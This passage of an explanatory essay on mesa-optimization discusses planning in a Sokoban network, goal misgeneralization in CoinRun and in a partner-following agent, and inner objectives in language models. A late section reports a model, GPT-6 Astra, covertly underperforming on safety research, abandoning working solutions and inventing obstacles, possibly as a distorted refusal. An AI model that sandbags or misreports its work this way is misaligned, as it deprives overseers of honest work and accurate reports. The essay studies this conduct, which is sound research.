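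| Change to the hidden state | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, planned direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, planned direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore help determine what the agent does, and the agent will carry out a worse plan if researchers write one into its memory.

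### Does the network search, or only hold a plan?

A network can hold a plan without having searched for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They could read the future movements of boxes from the network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to have learned to circle to get more time to plan.

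But they found no sign that the network held competing plans at once or gave each plan a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, as they defined it. It might have been using learned rules of thumb to improve a single plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined the hidden state's 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board, and identified 59 that represent future paths. Erasing these 59 channels at each step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

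They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

1. Activity starts in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. The weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards or backwards, and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a path that leads nowhere and erases it, which lets another path take its place.
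4. Where two paths for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the hidden state at first, and one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. So the network represents competing plans, at least briefly, and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

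Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts rather than just predicting. This is the clearest case so far, because the network generates partial plans, discards bad ones and selects among the rest. A sceptic could still object that it doesn't score complete plans. It tends to choose the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target sooner, without comparing their lengths.

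The agent's internal objective also differs from the reward in how it treats path length. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a ten-step detour cancelled the reward for placing one box on a target. Yet the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect length at all, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They call the difference benign, and it is very mild, because the agent's objective is still to put boxes on targets and its planning process normally favours short routes.

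The network's design probably helped. A version with an LSTM that lacked the board-like layout solved only 74% of levels, and Guez and colleagues found that a simple LSTM gained nothing from waiting. The bandit agents of 2016 were also simple LSTMs, so the Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce search, but they don't show that it did so in those agents. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in an agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

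The Sokoban player, whose memory holds a plan, is not a meta-RL agent either. The whole puzzle is visible from the start and the rules never change, so the player has no hidden task to learn about.

### Agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal

The red-door example in the previous section was imaginary, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in real agents. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

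This is goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent loses its skill. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because if an agent plans with a wrong idea of what is rewarding, understanding its surroundings better will make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Agents made different mistakes in other games. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they were plentiful later, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

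More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare levels can matter so much. Suppose the coin, worth 10 points, is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses that coin loses only 0.01 points per level on average, a loss so small that ordinary training may never correct the behavior. Its regret on the unusual level is 10 points, so a method that seeks out levels with high regret will train on that level much more often. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

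These experiments define an agent's goal by its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if assuming that it maximizes some reward explains its actions better than assuming that it follows a fixed policy with no goal. They did not look for a search process or a represented objective inside the networks. Their agents were feedforward networks with no memory, so they could not learn from reaching the end of a level and getting no reward.

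### The agent that followed a bad partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, describes a meta-RL agent that made such a mistake even though it received its rewards as inputs and could respond to them. Shah had argued in 2020 that learning within a lifetime was to be expected.

The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and several marked locations. It has to visit the locations in a particular order, which it doesn't know at the start. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and its last reward is part of its input. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the locations in the right order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone. This is learning within a lifetime, since the order was not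 in the agent's weights.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the locations in the worst possible order and never left. The agent kept following it, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle have worked out from its own rewards that it was going to the wrong places.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that it follows an incorrect demonstration and then repeats the incorrect path after the demonstrator has gone. The results don't show whether the agent remembers a path through space or an order of locations. Moving the locations as the demonstrator leaves would test which it is.

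This case matches the worry about meta-RL more closely than CoinRun does, because the fast learning works but serves the wrong goal. It also shows that including reward in the agent's input is no safeguard if the agent never needed to use it in that situation during training. Following the partner was always rewarded in training, so the outer loop never trained the agent to abandon a partner after a penalty.

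However, it doesn't establish that the agent has a goal of following partners. The agent may have a fixed habit of following, or it may have a mistaken belief, like the predictor trained on two biased coins that could never conclude that a coin was fair. If its training in effect ruled out bad partners, even many penalties might not change its estimate of where the next reward was. A probe could help distinguish these explanations. If the hidden state predicted a penalty at the next location and the agent went there anyway, a mistaken belief would not explain its choice. A habit still might, so researchers would also have to find out whether the agent was choosing between alternatives.

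### Objectives inside language models

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal, even though they appear to reason. A language model can write out several options and choose one, which looks like search. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to correct its own reasoning. But the written reasoning doesn't show what the model's choice depended on.

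Networks at this scale are also much harder to examine. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, and the analysis of them applies to any level. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues note that the most extensive work on language models explains individual responses, and each explanation holds only for that prompt.

Most of the evidence is therefore behavioural, and behaviour can be troubling without revealing an inner objective. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

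At least three explanations fit these results:

- Training may have rewarded the behaviour by accident. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. If the reward favoured the behaviour, the model's goal need not differ from the reward at all, only from what OpenAI intended.
- The model may have learned to avoid requests that resemble harmful ones. The drop was associated with its ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that for many of these tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Poor work could be a distorted form of refusal, with no plan behind it.
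- The model may represent an objective of its own and have chosen poor work as a way to serve it.

Only the last of these explanations involves a mesa-objective. To support it, researchers would need evidence like that for Sokoban. They would have to find the objective in the model's activations, change it, and see the model's choices shift towards the new objective across many different tasks. A model that covertly does poor safety research is a serious problem whichever explanation is right.

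### Which properties occur together?

None of these systems has clearly shown all three of learning within a lifetime, search among possible actions, and a goal that conflicts with the training reward.

| System | Learns with frozen weights | Searches among actions | Goal differs from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit agents of 2016 | yes | not shown | not shown |
| Regression transformers | yes | no, but they optimize a predictive model | no |
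| Sokoban network | no hidden task to learn | yes, by a reasonable reading | slightly, in how it treats length |
| CoinRun agent | no memory | not shown | in behaviour |
| Partner-following agent | yes | not shown | in behaviour |
| Language models | yes, in context | unresolved | unresolved |

Researchers could look for all three with existing methods. They could train a Sokoban network on levels with targets of several colours, where only one colour earns a reward and the network has to discover which in each lifetime. In training, the rewarded targets would always lie along the same wall. The researchers would then move those targets away from the wall and read the path channels. If the network had found the right colour but its plans still led to the wall, the wrong goal would be visible in the search itself.
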